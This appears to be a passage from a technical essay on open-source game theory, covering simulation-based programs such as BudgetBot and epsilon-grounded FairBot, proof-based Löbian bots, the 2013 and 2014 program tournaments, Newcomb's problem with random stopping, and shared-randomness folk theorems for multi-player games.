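*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, a program with this weakness. It simulates its opponent for up to one second and makes the same move, or defects if the simulation hasn't finished by then. Two BudgetBots therefore defect against each other, although each would cooperate with a program that simply cooperates.

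BudgetBot can also defect against NiceProbeInspector, even after that program has correctly judged it to be cooperative. NiceProbeInspector analyzes its opponent's code without running it. It edits a copy of the code so that every call for the inspector's own move returns "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. In BudgetBot, the edit removes the only slow step, so the timer can't run out and the inspector cooperates. But in the real game, BudgetBot has to run the inspector, including its analysis, and defects if that takes more than a second.

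With the payoffs used so far, BudgetBot would then earn 4 and the inspector nothing. This can happen by accident, but an owner who noticed it could also shorten the limit to a hundredth of a second and exploit slow inspectors with code that still passes the check. The post treats the problem as general, since any program that has to reach a conclusion about its opponent with limited resources may fail to do so, whatever method it uses.

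### A budget that programs pass down

One reply to *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposed counting computation steps instead of seconds. The real program receives an allotment of steps, which the reply calls "gas". When it simulates its opponent, it gives the simulation part of its remaining gas, and the simulated opponent can give part of that to a simulation of its own. Together, the nested runs can't use more than the original allotment, even if each of them starts several others. Step counts also don't depend on how busy the computer is, and a program can't use them up by sleeping.

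A budget of this kind still limits the depth, but the depth now depends on how many steps the programs use. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 steps, and each copy of the policy uses 100 and passes on the rest. Ten copies run before the budget runs out and the default applies. If the policy wastes 10 steps, each copy uses 110, and only nine can run.

A contrarian can use this to choose between an even and an odd depth. With a one-boxing default, it uses 100 steps and earns $1,001,000 at depth 10. With a two-boxing default, it uses 110 steps and earns the same amount at depth 9. The combinations that closed the loophole for a fixed depth therefore don't work here. The designer would have to count the levels separately and make the budget large enough that the simulation always reaches the level limit before the budget runs out. The remaining budget should also be hidden from the agent, because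 the real agent starts with more than any of its copies and could use that to tell that it is the real one.

### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in 2013 in which programs could read and run each other's source code. Each program had ten seconds to answer. A program that failed to do so received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector. Mennen intended this rule to prevent programs from gaining by failing to finish or by making an opponent fail.

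According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the tournament had 21 entries, and the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner mostly defected. Chance had a large effect on these scores, because each pair played only once. Three identical entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, these three cooperators all averaged about 26.1, and the official winner dropped to third.

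An entry by Quinn had the highest average in the repeated runs, 37.08 points. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and, against everyone else, slept for nine seconds, then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice without a timer would exceed the ten-second limit. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway, which would leave each side with one point, and wanted them to get zero instead. The rules prevented an entry from gaining points through an opponent's failure, but lowering a rival's score could still help it finish ahead in the tournament.

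The sleeping probably did little for Quinn's average. Quinn scored no more against an opponent that ran out of time than against one that defected, and at least one program that timed out had cooperated with another entry that always defected. That entry averaged 36.15 without the delay. Several of the more elaborate programs had also protected themselves by running their simulations under a timer and defecting if it ran out.

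BloodyShrimp's entry looked for programs with counters. It noted the length of the opponent's code and defected if the length changed between simulated copies. So8res had published a template in which the original program drew its starting number at random, while its copies contained an ordinary number. Opponents could therefore recognise the original by its text, although they couldn't guess the number. BloodyShrimp expected many entrants to use such programs, but few did, and the entry gained mostly from simpler programs that tested their opponents once or twice. It averaged 34.37 points, and So8res's entry averaged 32.93.

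These results are weak evidence of how well depth limits work when most programs use them. The entry that always defected was written as a copier with an extra check, and its author had expected many more copiers to cooperate with. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls that many entries in an early tournament of this kind looked for particular words in the opponent's code, which he thinks had little to do with the strategic problem. One participant in 2013 predicted that a "level-2 bot" would win a second tournament. Such a bot beats the program that would most obviously beat the first tournament's entries.

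### The 2014 tournament

The next tournament, in 2014, used a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Its eleven programs could not read each other's code, but could run each other from any history of moves they chose. Each had five seconds per move. Many simulated how the opponent would play in later rounds. If each nested simulation looks at a later round than the one before, the chain of simulations can end without a separate depth counter, because there is no round after 100.

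Entrants treated slow opponents in opposite ways. One program cooperated if a test simulation took longer than 10 milliseconds, and another defected if its simulation didn't finish. DavidMonRoBot, which tied for first place, simulated for only a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents could simulate it without running out of time. It also ran each opponent against a program that never answered in time. If the opponent still produced a move, DavidMonRoBot treated it as a program that didn't simulate and looked for ways to exploit it.

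The tournament software also handled timeouts incorrectly. The function that enforced them caught every interruption, including ones meant for a different level, so nested time limits could behave unpredictably. In a trial before the tournament, a test program that did the opposite of its opponent's simulated move beat one of the sample programs 500 to 0 in every match, because a simulation that should have timed out returned an answer.

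The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker programs in stages. In 963 runs, three programs that simulated their opponents reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout, and tied. In another 32, the program TatForTit won by exploiting the known last round. It defected against DavidMonRoBot in round 99 and against CheeseBot, the other joint winner, in round 98, finishing each match five points ahead.

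## Simulation that stops at random

An agent can exploit a depth limit because the levels of simulation differ. Each program can instead stop at random. At each level, it returns a default with a small probability, epsilon (ε), and otherwise runs the other program. The chain of simulations still ends, but every level looks the same.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the standard program of this kind, the epsilon-grounded FairBot. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating with probability epsilon and otherwise running its opponent and returning the same move:

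```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "give"
    return opponent(fair_bot)
```

### What it replaced, and who had the idea

Earlier work on program games relied on programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Preston McAfee described one in 1984, and J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz did so later. Such programs can enforce almost any agreement that leaves both players better off than mutual defection. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always gives and another who gives only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. Neither owner can gain by switching to a different program, because the other program would then always take. But the owners must agree on one text in advance, which FairBot does not require.

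The random stop is older than Oesterheld's paper. In the discussion before the 2013 tournament, a participant described a program called MimicBot that worked in the same way. The researcher Jessica Taylor later proposed NicerBot, which cooperates with probability epsilon and otherwise uses a reflective oracle to find the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability. Oesterheld's paper cites her comment, extends the method to other two-player games, and proves what the resulting programs have in common with strategies for repeated games.

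*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a slightly different NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is epsilon higher than the one it expects from its opponent. One objection in the paper is that this program is not a best response to itself. If epsilon is 0.01 and the opponent cooperates 99 per cent of the time, NicerBot cooperates every time, so the opponent averages 3.01, more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Against FairBot the same opponent averages about 2.98, because FairBot copies 99 per cent of its defections.

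### Why it halts, and how long it takes

Let N be the number of calls nested inside one run of FairBot against another FairBot. The run makes at least k nested calls only if the first k draws all fail to stop it, so

P(N ≥ k) = (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This probability approaches zero as k grows. A run that never ended would have to pass every k, so its probability is zero, and the program halts with probability 1. Adding these probabilities for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of nested calls:

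(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

A run makes an average of 19 nested calls when epsilon is 0.05 and 99 when it is 0.01. At 0.01, half of all runs make fewer than 69 nested calls, but about 1 in 100 makes more than 458. If each call took two seconds, as it might with a language model, an average run would take over three minutes and 1 run in 100 would take more than fifteen. A game needs two runs, one for each player.

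Only one of the two programs has to contain the random stop. If FairBot faces the simple program that always runs its opponent and copies the resulting move, only every second level can end the chain. The run still halts with probability 1, but the average number of levels roughly doubles.

The proof requires a fresh random draw at each level. If the environment duplicated the random number generator's state for every copy, each copy would draw the same number as the original. Either the original would stop at once or no copy would ever stop, so the program would run forever with probability 1 − ε. Duplicating the state would therefore bring back the regress, although it helped ordinary training in the simplest Newcomb environment.

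The opponent must also finish its own work and must not start too many simulations. If each program runs two others, as it might in a three-player game, the calls multiply faster than a small epsilon can stop them.

### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose an opponent gives to FairBot with probability p. FairBot then gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Each player receives 3 when the other gives and adds 1 by taking, so the opponent's average payoff is

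3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

An opponent that always takes earns 1 + 3ε, and one that always gives earns 3. If ε is below two thirds, the payoff rises with p, the probability of giving, so always giving earns the most. If ε is exactly two thirds, every p earns the same. Therefore, if ε is at most two thirds, two FairBots form a program equilibrium in which both always give.

The calculation uses the same p for the real game and the simulation. That is reasonable because the opponent receives the same input in both, the text of FairBot. Unlike a copier's text, FairBot's text contains no number that differs between the two.

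| Epsilon | Average nested calls | Number of calls that about 1 run in 100 exceeds | Payoff for always taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 43 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 89 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 458 | 1.03 |

A smaller epsilon takes more computing time, and a larger one reduces what a defector loses by defecting. Even at 0.1, however, a defector earns less than half of what a cooperator earns. If the opponents are known to respond to incentives, there is little reason to run 99 calls when 9 would be enough.

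### The link to tit-for-tat

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld describes FairBot as the same strategy inside a single game. The innermost simulation, where a program stops without looking at its opponent, corresponds to the first round. Each level above it corresponds to one more round, and the real move corresponds to the last round.

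The payoffs match exactly if the repeated game ends after each round with probability ε and only the last round's payoff counts. Against an opponent that always defects, tit-for-tat cooperates only in round one. Round one is also the last with probability ε, so the defector averages 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε, as above. Tit-for-tat averages 1 − ε.

The general version of the program has two parts for a designer to fill in, an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's simulated move:

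```
def grounded_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return opening_move()
    return respond(opponent(grounded_bot))
```

Any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can supply these parts. Oesterheld proves that the resulting program inherits properties of the strategy, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. For FairBot, this is (1 + 3ε) − (1 − ε) = 4ε, or 0.04 when ε is 0.01.

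A response rule can also build up cooperation gradually. Suppose each player contributes between 0 and 10 to a joint project, and the program contributes 0 if it doesn't simulate its opponent, and otherwise one more than its opponent did in the simulation, up to the maximum. When two such programs meet, the innermost simulated program contributes 0, the next contributes 1, and so on. At an epsilon of 0.01, each real program contributes the full 10 about 90 per cent of the time. Against an opponent that never contributes, the program would still contribute 1 in 99 per cent of games, just as the same strategy in a repeated game would contribute 1 in every round after the first.

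Strategies with longer memories do not fit this template. A strategy that punishes any past defection, for example, would have to simulate several earlier rounds, which again raises the problem of multiplying calls.

### Newcomb's problem with a random stop

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can use the same method. Suppose again that the environment shows the agent the forecast that determined whether the opaque box is full:

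```
def predictor(policy):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return default
    forecast = predictor(policy)
    return policy(forecast)
```

With epsilon at 0.01, the four deterministic policies earn the following averages.

| Policy | Default one-box | Default two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-boxes | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Copies the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
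| Does the opposite | about $503,000 | about $498,000 |

Once in a hundred runs, the predictor stops before simulating anything and predicts the default. In those runs, an agent that always one-boxes finds an empty box if the default is two-boxing, and an agent that always two-boxes finds a full box if the default is one-boxing.

The contrarian could earn $1,001,000 every time against a predictor with the wrong fixed depth. When the simulation stops at random, the contrarian's result still depends on whether the number of reversals is even or odd, but that number is random. With a one-boxing default, the box is full when the number is even, which happens with probability 1/(2 − ε), or about 50.3 per cent.

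A short calculation covers every policy, including those that choose at random. Let q be the probability that the forecast is "one-box", and let r be the overall probability that the policy one-boxes after reading a forecast. Let d be 1 if the default is one-boxing and 0 if it is two-boxing. Then

q = εd + (1 − ε)r.

The same r applies to the copies and to the real agent, because the predictor produces every forecast by the same random process. The average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − r), which becomes

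1,000,000εd + 1,000 + r[1,000,000(1 − ε) − 1,000].

The bracket is positive when epsilon is below 0.999. The payoff then rises with r whatever the default is, so no policy can beat one that always one-boxes. The threshold is one minus the ratio of the two sums, or 1 − 1,000/1,000,000. The same rule gives a threshold of 1 − 1/3, or two thirds, for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The values of q, r and the average payoff would be the same if the agent called the predictor and received an independent answer instead of reading the forecast that filled the box. The policy could then contain the call that started the original regress, and the run would still halt with probability 1.

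### What the default still decides

For most policies, a smaller ε makes the default matter less. A policy that copies the forecast is the exception, as with a fixed depth. Its r equals q, so the equation above becomes q = εd + (1 − ε)q, and the only solution is q = d, however small ε is.

Without the random stop, every value of q is consistent for a copying policy. The stop removes that ambiguity by letting the designer choose the answer. For policies that already had a single consistent q, the stop changes little. The contrarian's q, for example, moves from one half to 0.503 or 0.497. As epsilon shrinks, q approaches b/(1 − a + b), the formula derived earlier for consistent forecasts, where a and b are the policy's chances of one-boxing after each forecast. A predictor that stops at random can therefore produce nearly consistent forecasts without a reflective oracle.

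As before, a designer must set the default to two-boxing to make always one-boxing the only best policy. With a random stop and an epsilon of 0.01, an agent that always one-boxes then finds the box empty in one run out of a hundred. Making this rarer takes more computation.

Small errors can make a copying policy's payoff depend much less on the default. Suppose the default is two-boxing and the policy copies "one-box" perfectly, but one-boxes 1 per cent of the time after reading "two-box". A single slip anywhere in the chain turns every later forecast into "one-box". With epsilon at 0.01, the average payoff rises from $1,000 to about $498,000. If the default is one-boxing and the policy instead two-boxes 1 per cent of the time after reading "one-box", the average payoff falls from $1,000,000 to about $503,000.

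Two FairBots also copy each other, so their cooperation depends entirely on the opening "give". If both owners replaced it with "take", both programs would always take, and each owner would earn 1. Simulation alone would not lead the programs to give. But the pair would not be a program equilibrium when epsilon is small, since an owner who switched to a program that always gives would earn 3(1 − ε), or 2.97 when epsilon is 0.01.

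If the defaults differ, the result depends on which program stops first. Each program then gives about half the time and earns about 2 on average. In the coordination game where both players earn 2 for matching on A, 1 for matching on B and nothing otherwise, two copying programs with different defaults would match only half the time. They would average 0.75 each, less than the 1 they would earn if both chose B. The method works best when the designers already agree which outcome is good, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Where several kinds of cooperation divide the gains differently, the designers still need to agree on a default.

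### What training finds

Random stopping changes which policy earns the most, but it does not correct the learner's estimate of the slope. When a program is trained against FairBot with epsilon at 0.01, its payoff rises by 1.97 as p goes from 0 to 1. A learner that credits only the real move still estimates that giving lowers its payoff by 1, so with independent draws it moves towards always taking, and the program's payoff falls from 3 to 1.03. In the Newcomb environment with a one-boxing default, the same way of learning lowers the average reward from $1,000,000 to $11,000.

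A complete policy gradient needs a term for every simulated action that led to the forecast. With epsilon at 0.01 there are 99 of these on average, and the number varies from run to run, so the estimate is likely to be noisy. A larger epsilon such as 0.1 seems better for training, because it shortens the chain to an average of 9 simulated actions while always one-boxing keeps a large advantage.

### Wasted computation

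Filan objects that two FairBots spend a long time simulating each other without learning anything, and that a smaller epsilon makes this worse. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a program could analyse both sides before running them. It would draw the depth directly from the distribution of N, take the opening move of whichever program stops at that depth, and apply the two response rules in turn. For two FairBots, the opening move is always "give" and both rules return their input unchanged, so the program can return "give" without any nested calls.

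This shortcut doesn't need a general method for proving things about programs. Oesterheld compares it to a compiler, which recognises certain patterns and replaces them with faster code. Drawing the depth in advance saves less when the opponent is an unfamiliar program. The environment can start with the default and work upwards, which avoids keeping hundreds of unfinished calls in memory, but it still has to run the policy at each level.

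The Newcomb environment can usually avoid simulating the whole chain. If the policy is deterministic and its only input is the forecast, the environment can run it once for each of the two forecasts, store the answers, and look up the rest of the chain. If the policy chooses at random, the environment can estimate a and b by sampling and calculate q from them.

Without a shortcut, long chains can make an opponent run out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that BudgetBot, the program that defects if its simulation takes more than a second, would time out against FairBot just as it would against the slow inspector. Suppose each call takes 10 milliseconds and FairBot's epsilon is 0.01. FairBot then gets about 50 chances to stop within the second, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that it doesn't stop at any of them. BudgetBot would therefore defect in most games,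 even though it would cooperate whenever the chain finished in time.

### Cooperating with programs that always cooperate

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Filan finds this sad and thinks a good program should defect if its opponent would cooperate anyway. Oesterheld offers two replies.

He first questions whether exploiting such programs is always wise, because the opponent's owner may have chosen a program at random. The owner might sometimes submit a program that always gives, sometimes one that gives only to programs that give to the first, and so on. These are the copiers from the depth-limited Prisoner's Dilemma, with the starting number hidden. Suppose the owner submits copier n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is 0.01. A program that takes from copier 0 and gives to all the others gains 1 point in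 1 per cent of games. But it loses 3 points in the 0.99 per cent of games where it meets copier 1, which simulates it against copier 0 and so takes from it. Its average is about 2.98, compared with 3 for always giving. A program that takes from copier 0 and otherwise copies its opponent averages only 1.03, because every copier above 0 takes from it.

The argument depends on opponents that run such tests. Filan replies that most things an agent meets, such as a water bottle, were not designed to test it, and that people do submit naive programs to tournaments. Oesterheld accepts that a tournament entrant should mostly try to exploit these programs. He guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of entries fundamentally don't work, while very few use a sophisticated hierarchy of tests. If a FairBot is given an exception that lets it exploit unconditional cooperators, it gains 1 unit of payoff from each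 of them and loses about 2 to each opponent that tests for the exception. The exception therefore raises its total payoff only if unconditional cooperators outnumber the testers by more than about two to one.

His other reply is that the exception is hard to write. It depends on whether the opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected, but FairBot doesn't defect against an opponent that cooperates, so there is no actual defection to examine. In a repeated game, tit-for-tat could defect once in round 20 to test the response. A program in a single game can run its opponent against some other program that always defects, but the opponent may treat that program differently from FairBot. Checking whether the opponent ever reads or runs its counterpart's code would identify the simplest cases. Oesterheld regards such checks as useful in a tournament but not as a satisfying solution.

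### Proof-based programs

The main alternative to simulation uses proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Writers call such programs Löbian because Löb's theorem explains why they cooperate with each other.

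Two of them seem certain to defect, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch (2016) writes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider the question without a hint, and that all of them, himself included, first answered wrongly. The argument for cooperation takes four steps. Let G be the statement "the program gives to its copy".

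1. If PA can prove G, the program finds the proof and gives, which makes G true.
2. PA can prove the previous step, because it follows from the program's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove G itself.
4. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other gives, and both give.

No ordinary program can search through all possible proofs and then report that none exists. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two programs with large enough limits still cooperate, even if the limits differ. A 2021 note on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a wider set of results, but says that bounded versions of them had yet to be proved.

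A simpler related program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. The proof is easy when the opponent is a copy, because both halves of the statement describe the same program on the same input. Neither program has an epsilon, so finding a proof doesn't get harder as the designer tries to make defection less profitable. But a proof requires some understanding of the opponent's code, which Cooper and colleagues doubted was possible for a large neural network. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for reliable beliefs that agents might form about each other in some other way. It is unclear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

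The designer of a proof-based program must also choose an outcome in advance. The labels "give" and "take" have no value in PA, so if two programs each searched for a proof that the other takes, and took if they found one, the same four steps would show that both take. The statement the designer chooses for the program to prove has the same role as FairBot's opening move.

### Why the two kinds cooperate

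Owners who choose different methods can still cooperate. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows, FairBot and the proof-based programs cooperate with one another. When FairBot faces the program that looks for a proof of its opponent's cooperation, PA can prove two facts from their code:

- If PA can prove that FairBot gives, the proof-based program gives.
- If the proof-based program gives, FairBot gives, either because it stops at random or because it copies.

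Together they imply that if PA can prove that FairBot gives, then FairBot gives. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that FairBot gives. The proof-based program finds the proof and gives, and FairBot gives too. For the program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, the second fact is enough without Löb's theorem.

FairBot's randomness complicates these proofs only a little. Oesterheld models a random program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random bits. If epsilon is 1/128, FairBot gives whenever the first seven bits are all zero, so the proofs need only two cases, one for strings that begin with seven zeros and one for all other strings.

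PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, is a proof-based program designed to exploit unconditional cooperators, so it requires an additional proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. To prove this about another proof-based program, PrudentBot has to assume that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA could prove anything, including that the opponent cooperates with the defector. FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require defection with a probability of at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. If ε is 0.01 and θ is 0.995, θ exceeds 1 − ε, so PrudentBot always defects and FairBot cooperates only 1 per cent of the time.

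If θ is in the permitted range and epsilon is at most two thirds, any two of these four programs form a program equilibrium in which both always cooperate. The program that cooperates only with exact copies is not in the group, because it defects against all four.

The result also depends on FairBot's opening move. If FairBot opened with "take", it would still take with probability epsilon even if the proof-based program gave. If PA is consistent, it could not then prove that FairBot gives, so the proof-based program would take and FairBot would copy it.

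## Running several simulations at once

Random stopping works if each program runs one other program, but it can fail if each call starts several. A call starts several when a program has to run two opponents or look back over several earlier rounds, or when a predictor runs a policy a hundred times to estimate how often it one-boxes.

### How the calls multiply

Suppose each program in a three-player game stops with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. If ε is less than one half, this is more than 1, so the average number of calls grows with each level. With ε at 0.01, there are on average about 4 calls two levels down and more than 900 ten levels down.

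Let h be the probability that such a run finishes. It finishes if the program stops at once, or if the program starts two runs and both of them finish:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability of finishing cannot exceed the smaller solution. When ε is 0.01, that solution is 1/99, so about 99 per cent of runs never end. When ε is one half, a run ends with probability 1, but the average number of calls is infinite.

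An ε above one half keeps the average number of simulations finite, but the program then acts without simulating its opponents more than half the time. If each copy of the policy called the predictor, the predictor that runs the policy a hundred times would need an ε above 0.99 and would return the default in nearly every run.

### When one simulation is enough

A program can avoid the problem by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 instead. Defecting therefore raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers each other player's payoff by 1.

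Suppose all three owners submit a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs one of the other two programs at random and copies its move. One owner then switches to a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that each of the others defects as a result. When one of them simulates, it runs the defector half the time and the third player half the time, so

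p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The owner who switches gains q and loses 2p. If ε is at most one third, the owner has no net gain, so the three original programs form a program equilibrium. The programs do not identify who defected first, and they don't have to, because in this game defecting hurts both of the other players equally.

### When a program must know who defected first

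Cooper and colleagues built a game in which this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can leave the others alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, each player ends with 6. Player 2's payoff from defecting depends on how the others respond.

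| Response to player 2's defection | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Player 3 defects | 8 |
| Player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 8 |
| Both | 5 |

Player 2 does worse than 6 only if both of the others respond. Suppose player 2 always defects, ε is very small, and player 1 simulates one of the others at random. Half the time, player 1 runs player 2's program, sees it defect, and takes 3 from player 2. The other half, player 1 runs player 3's program, which also defects because it has simulated player 2. Player 1 sees only player 3's defection, so it takes 3 from player 3 and gives it to player 2. Player 2's gains and losses from player 1 cancel out on average, leaving player 2 with an average of about 8.

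Player 1 cannot deter both players by simulating one more often than the other. To deter player 2, the chance of simulating player 2 would have to exceed the chance of simulating player 3 by at least two thirds, and deterring player 3 would require the opposite. Taking from whichever player was not simulated fails for a similar reason. Player 1 needs to see both players, and more than one level of each.

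### Fixing the depth in advance

The solution of Cooper and colleagues is to make all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first number below ε determines the depth:

```
def shared_bot(programs, r):
    T = 0
    while r[T] >= epsilon:
        T = T + 1
    history = []
    for t in range(1, T + 1):
        shorter = r[T + 1 - t:]     # removes T entries, then T - 1, ... then 1
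        moves = [run(p, programs, shorter) for p in programs]
        history.append(moves)
    return respond(history)
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is 0.04, which has two numbers before it, so T is 2. The program goes through the following steps.

1. It removes two entries and runs every program, including its own, on the list that starts with 0.04. Each program finds a number below 0.1 at once and makes its opening move.
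2. It removes one entry and runs every program on the list that starts with 0.35. For these runs T is 1, so each program first runs all the others on the list that starts with 0.04, then responds to the opening moves.
3. It now has a record of two rounds and chooses its real move in response.

The real game is in effect the third round. A simulated program receives a list that looks like any other random list, so it cannot determine how many entries a caller has removed. Because the record covers every player and every earlier round, the program can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including one that punishes whoever defected first.

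Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs halt against one another with probability 1, even if their owners choose different positive values of ε. With probability 1, only finitely many entries come before the first number below the smallest ε. Each nested call removes at least one entry, so this count falls at every level, and when it reaches zero, every program stops without simulating. The programs also halt if one owner submits a different program, provided that it never removes more than a fixed number of entries, does not run itself against the same opponents, and meets a few technical conditions.

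With three players and T = 10, the program above still makes more than a million nested calls, but only 30 of them are different, one for each player at each of the ten earlier rounds. For small ε, the average running time is infinite. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the response rule itself is fast enough.

### What shared random numbers make possible

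In a repeated game, players can support almost any agreement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The usual version requires that some combination of moves, possibly a random one, produce the agreed payoffs. It also requires that each player receive more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

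Cooper and colleagues prove the same theorem for their programs. For any payoffs that meet these two conditions, the programs form an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs at some small enough ε. In the game with the punisher, everyone can cooperate until somebody defects. In every later round, player 1 takes 3 from the first defector, and players 2 and 3 both defect. If ε is 0.1, a player 2 that always defects earns 11 when the real game is round one and 5 otherwise. Its average is 5.6, which is less than the 6 it would earn by cooperating.

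If each program also has a private list of random numbers, a player could use it to escape detection, because the others' simulations might show the program cooperating when it will really defect. The programs guard against this by replacing any simulated move that used the private list with a marker, which the response rule can treat as a defection. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld accepts that owners may find it hard to agree on such a rule, since private randomness is often harmless. He suggests that private randomness matters most in cases like that of a thief who picks one of twenty things to steal, where the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one.

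Filan also worries that everyone has to use the same source of random numbers and the same way of reading it. Oesterheld says this is a drawback that the simpler two-player program does not have. If owners choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game. If owners use different sources, they lose the benefits of sharing altogether.

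Owners without a trusted source can build one. Each owner puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine all the strings into one seed, from which they generate the list. If they combine the strings with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 in each position where an odd number of the strings have a 1, the seed is uniformly random as long as at least one owner chose their string uniformly at random and independently of the others.

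### Why simulation falls short without them

If no shared list exists, each program can pass its own private list to the programs it runs. The nesting still ends, but each program now runs a different simulated game. In the interview, Oesterheld describes two players who want to deter a third, Alice. One runs a simulation in which both punish Alice, so it punishes her in the real game, while the other runs a simulation in which everyone cooperates, so it cooperates.

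This is fatal when punishment takes two players. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one steals the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. (If several try, the two with the lowest numbers get 14 each.) A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

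With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate until somebody deviates and hire lawyers from then on. A thief gains 4 if the real game is the round of the first theft and loses 1 if it is a later round, so theft has no expected benefit if ε is at most one fifth.

Without a shared list, pirate 1 can read a random number just beyond the point where its list gives the signal to stop, and steal if that number is below 0.75. Every run inside pirate 2's simulation contains the same number at that point, so pirate 2 sees pirate 1 steal in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each detect the thief at most three quarters of the time, independently of each other. Even if each hires lawyers whenever it detects a theft, both do so in only 9 cases out of 16. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases. In the rest it gets 14 if it steals and 10 if it does not, which averages 13, so its overall average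 is 10.75. If the others respond by stealing instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

A cleverer program might do better, so Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result. It covers every program that uses the others' code only by running it, provided that no program can avoid a bad result by refusing to halt. (The definition also bars a program from running an opponent against a third program that inspects text, since the opponent's answer could then reveal how its code was written.)

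Call the depth of a run the number of levels of simulation nested inside it. A run of depth 5 contains only runs of depth 4 or less. If pirate 1 steals only in runs of depth 5 or more, the others can therefore see the theft only in runs of depth 6 or more. The proof uses this delay to show that someone can always steal profitably:

1. Take the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time. Suppose it is 5, and pirate 1 steals whenever it reaches depth 5.
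2. Stealing in return cannot deter pirate 1, which already averages at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 from its own thefts. The others must use lawyers.
3. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 steals and s the probability that pirate 2 reaches depth 6. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gains 4p when pirate 2 misses the theft and loses 1 when pirate 2 sees it. Deterrence requires 4p(1 − s) ≤ s. Since p is at least 0.75, s must be at least 0.75 too.
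4. Now suppose pirate 2 steals whenever it reaches depth 6. By the same argument, pirate 1 must reach depth 7 at least three quarters of the time. But 5 was the greatest depth for which that was true.

Programs that compare text avoid this problem. If each pirate's program cooperates when the other two programs are identical to it and hires a lawyer otherwise, anyone who submits a different program gets at most 9. Simulation without shared randomness therefore cannot support every outcome that text comparison can, although simulation tolerates small differences in code.

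The limit does not apply to every game. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, it doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. For these games, Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem for payoffs that the players can produce without coordinating their random choices. The game with the punisher is one of these games, so its players can all cooperate without a shared list.

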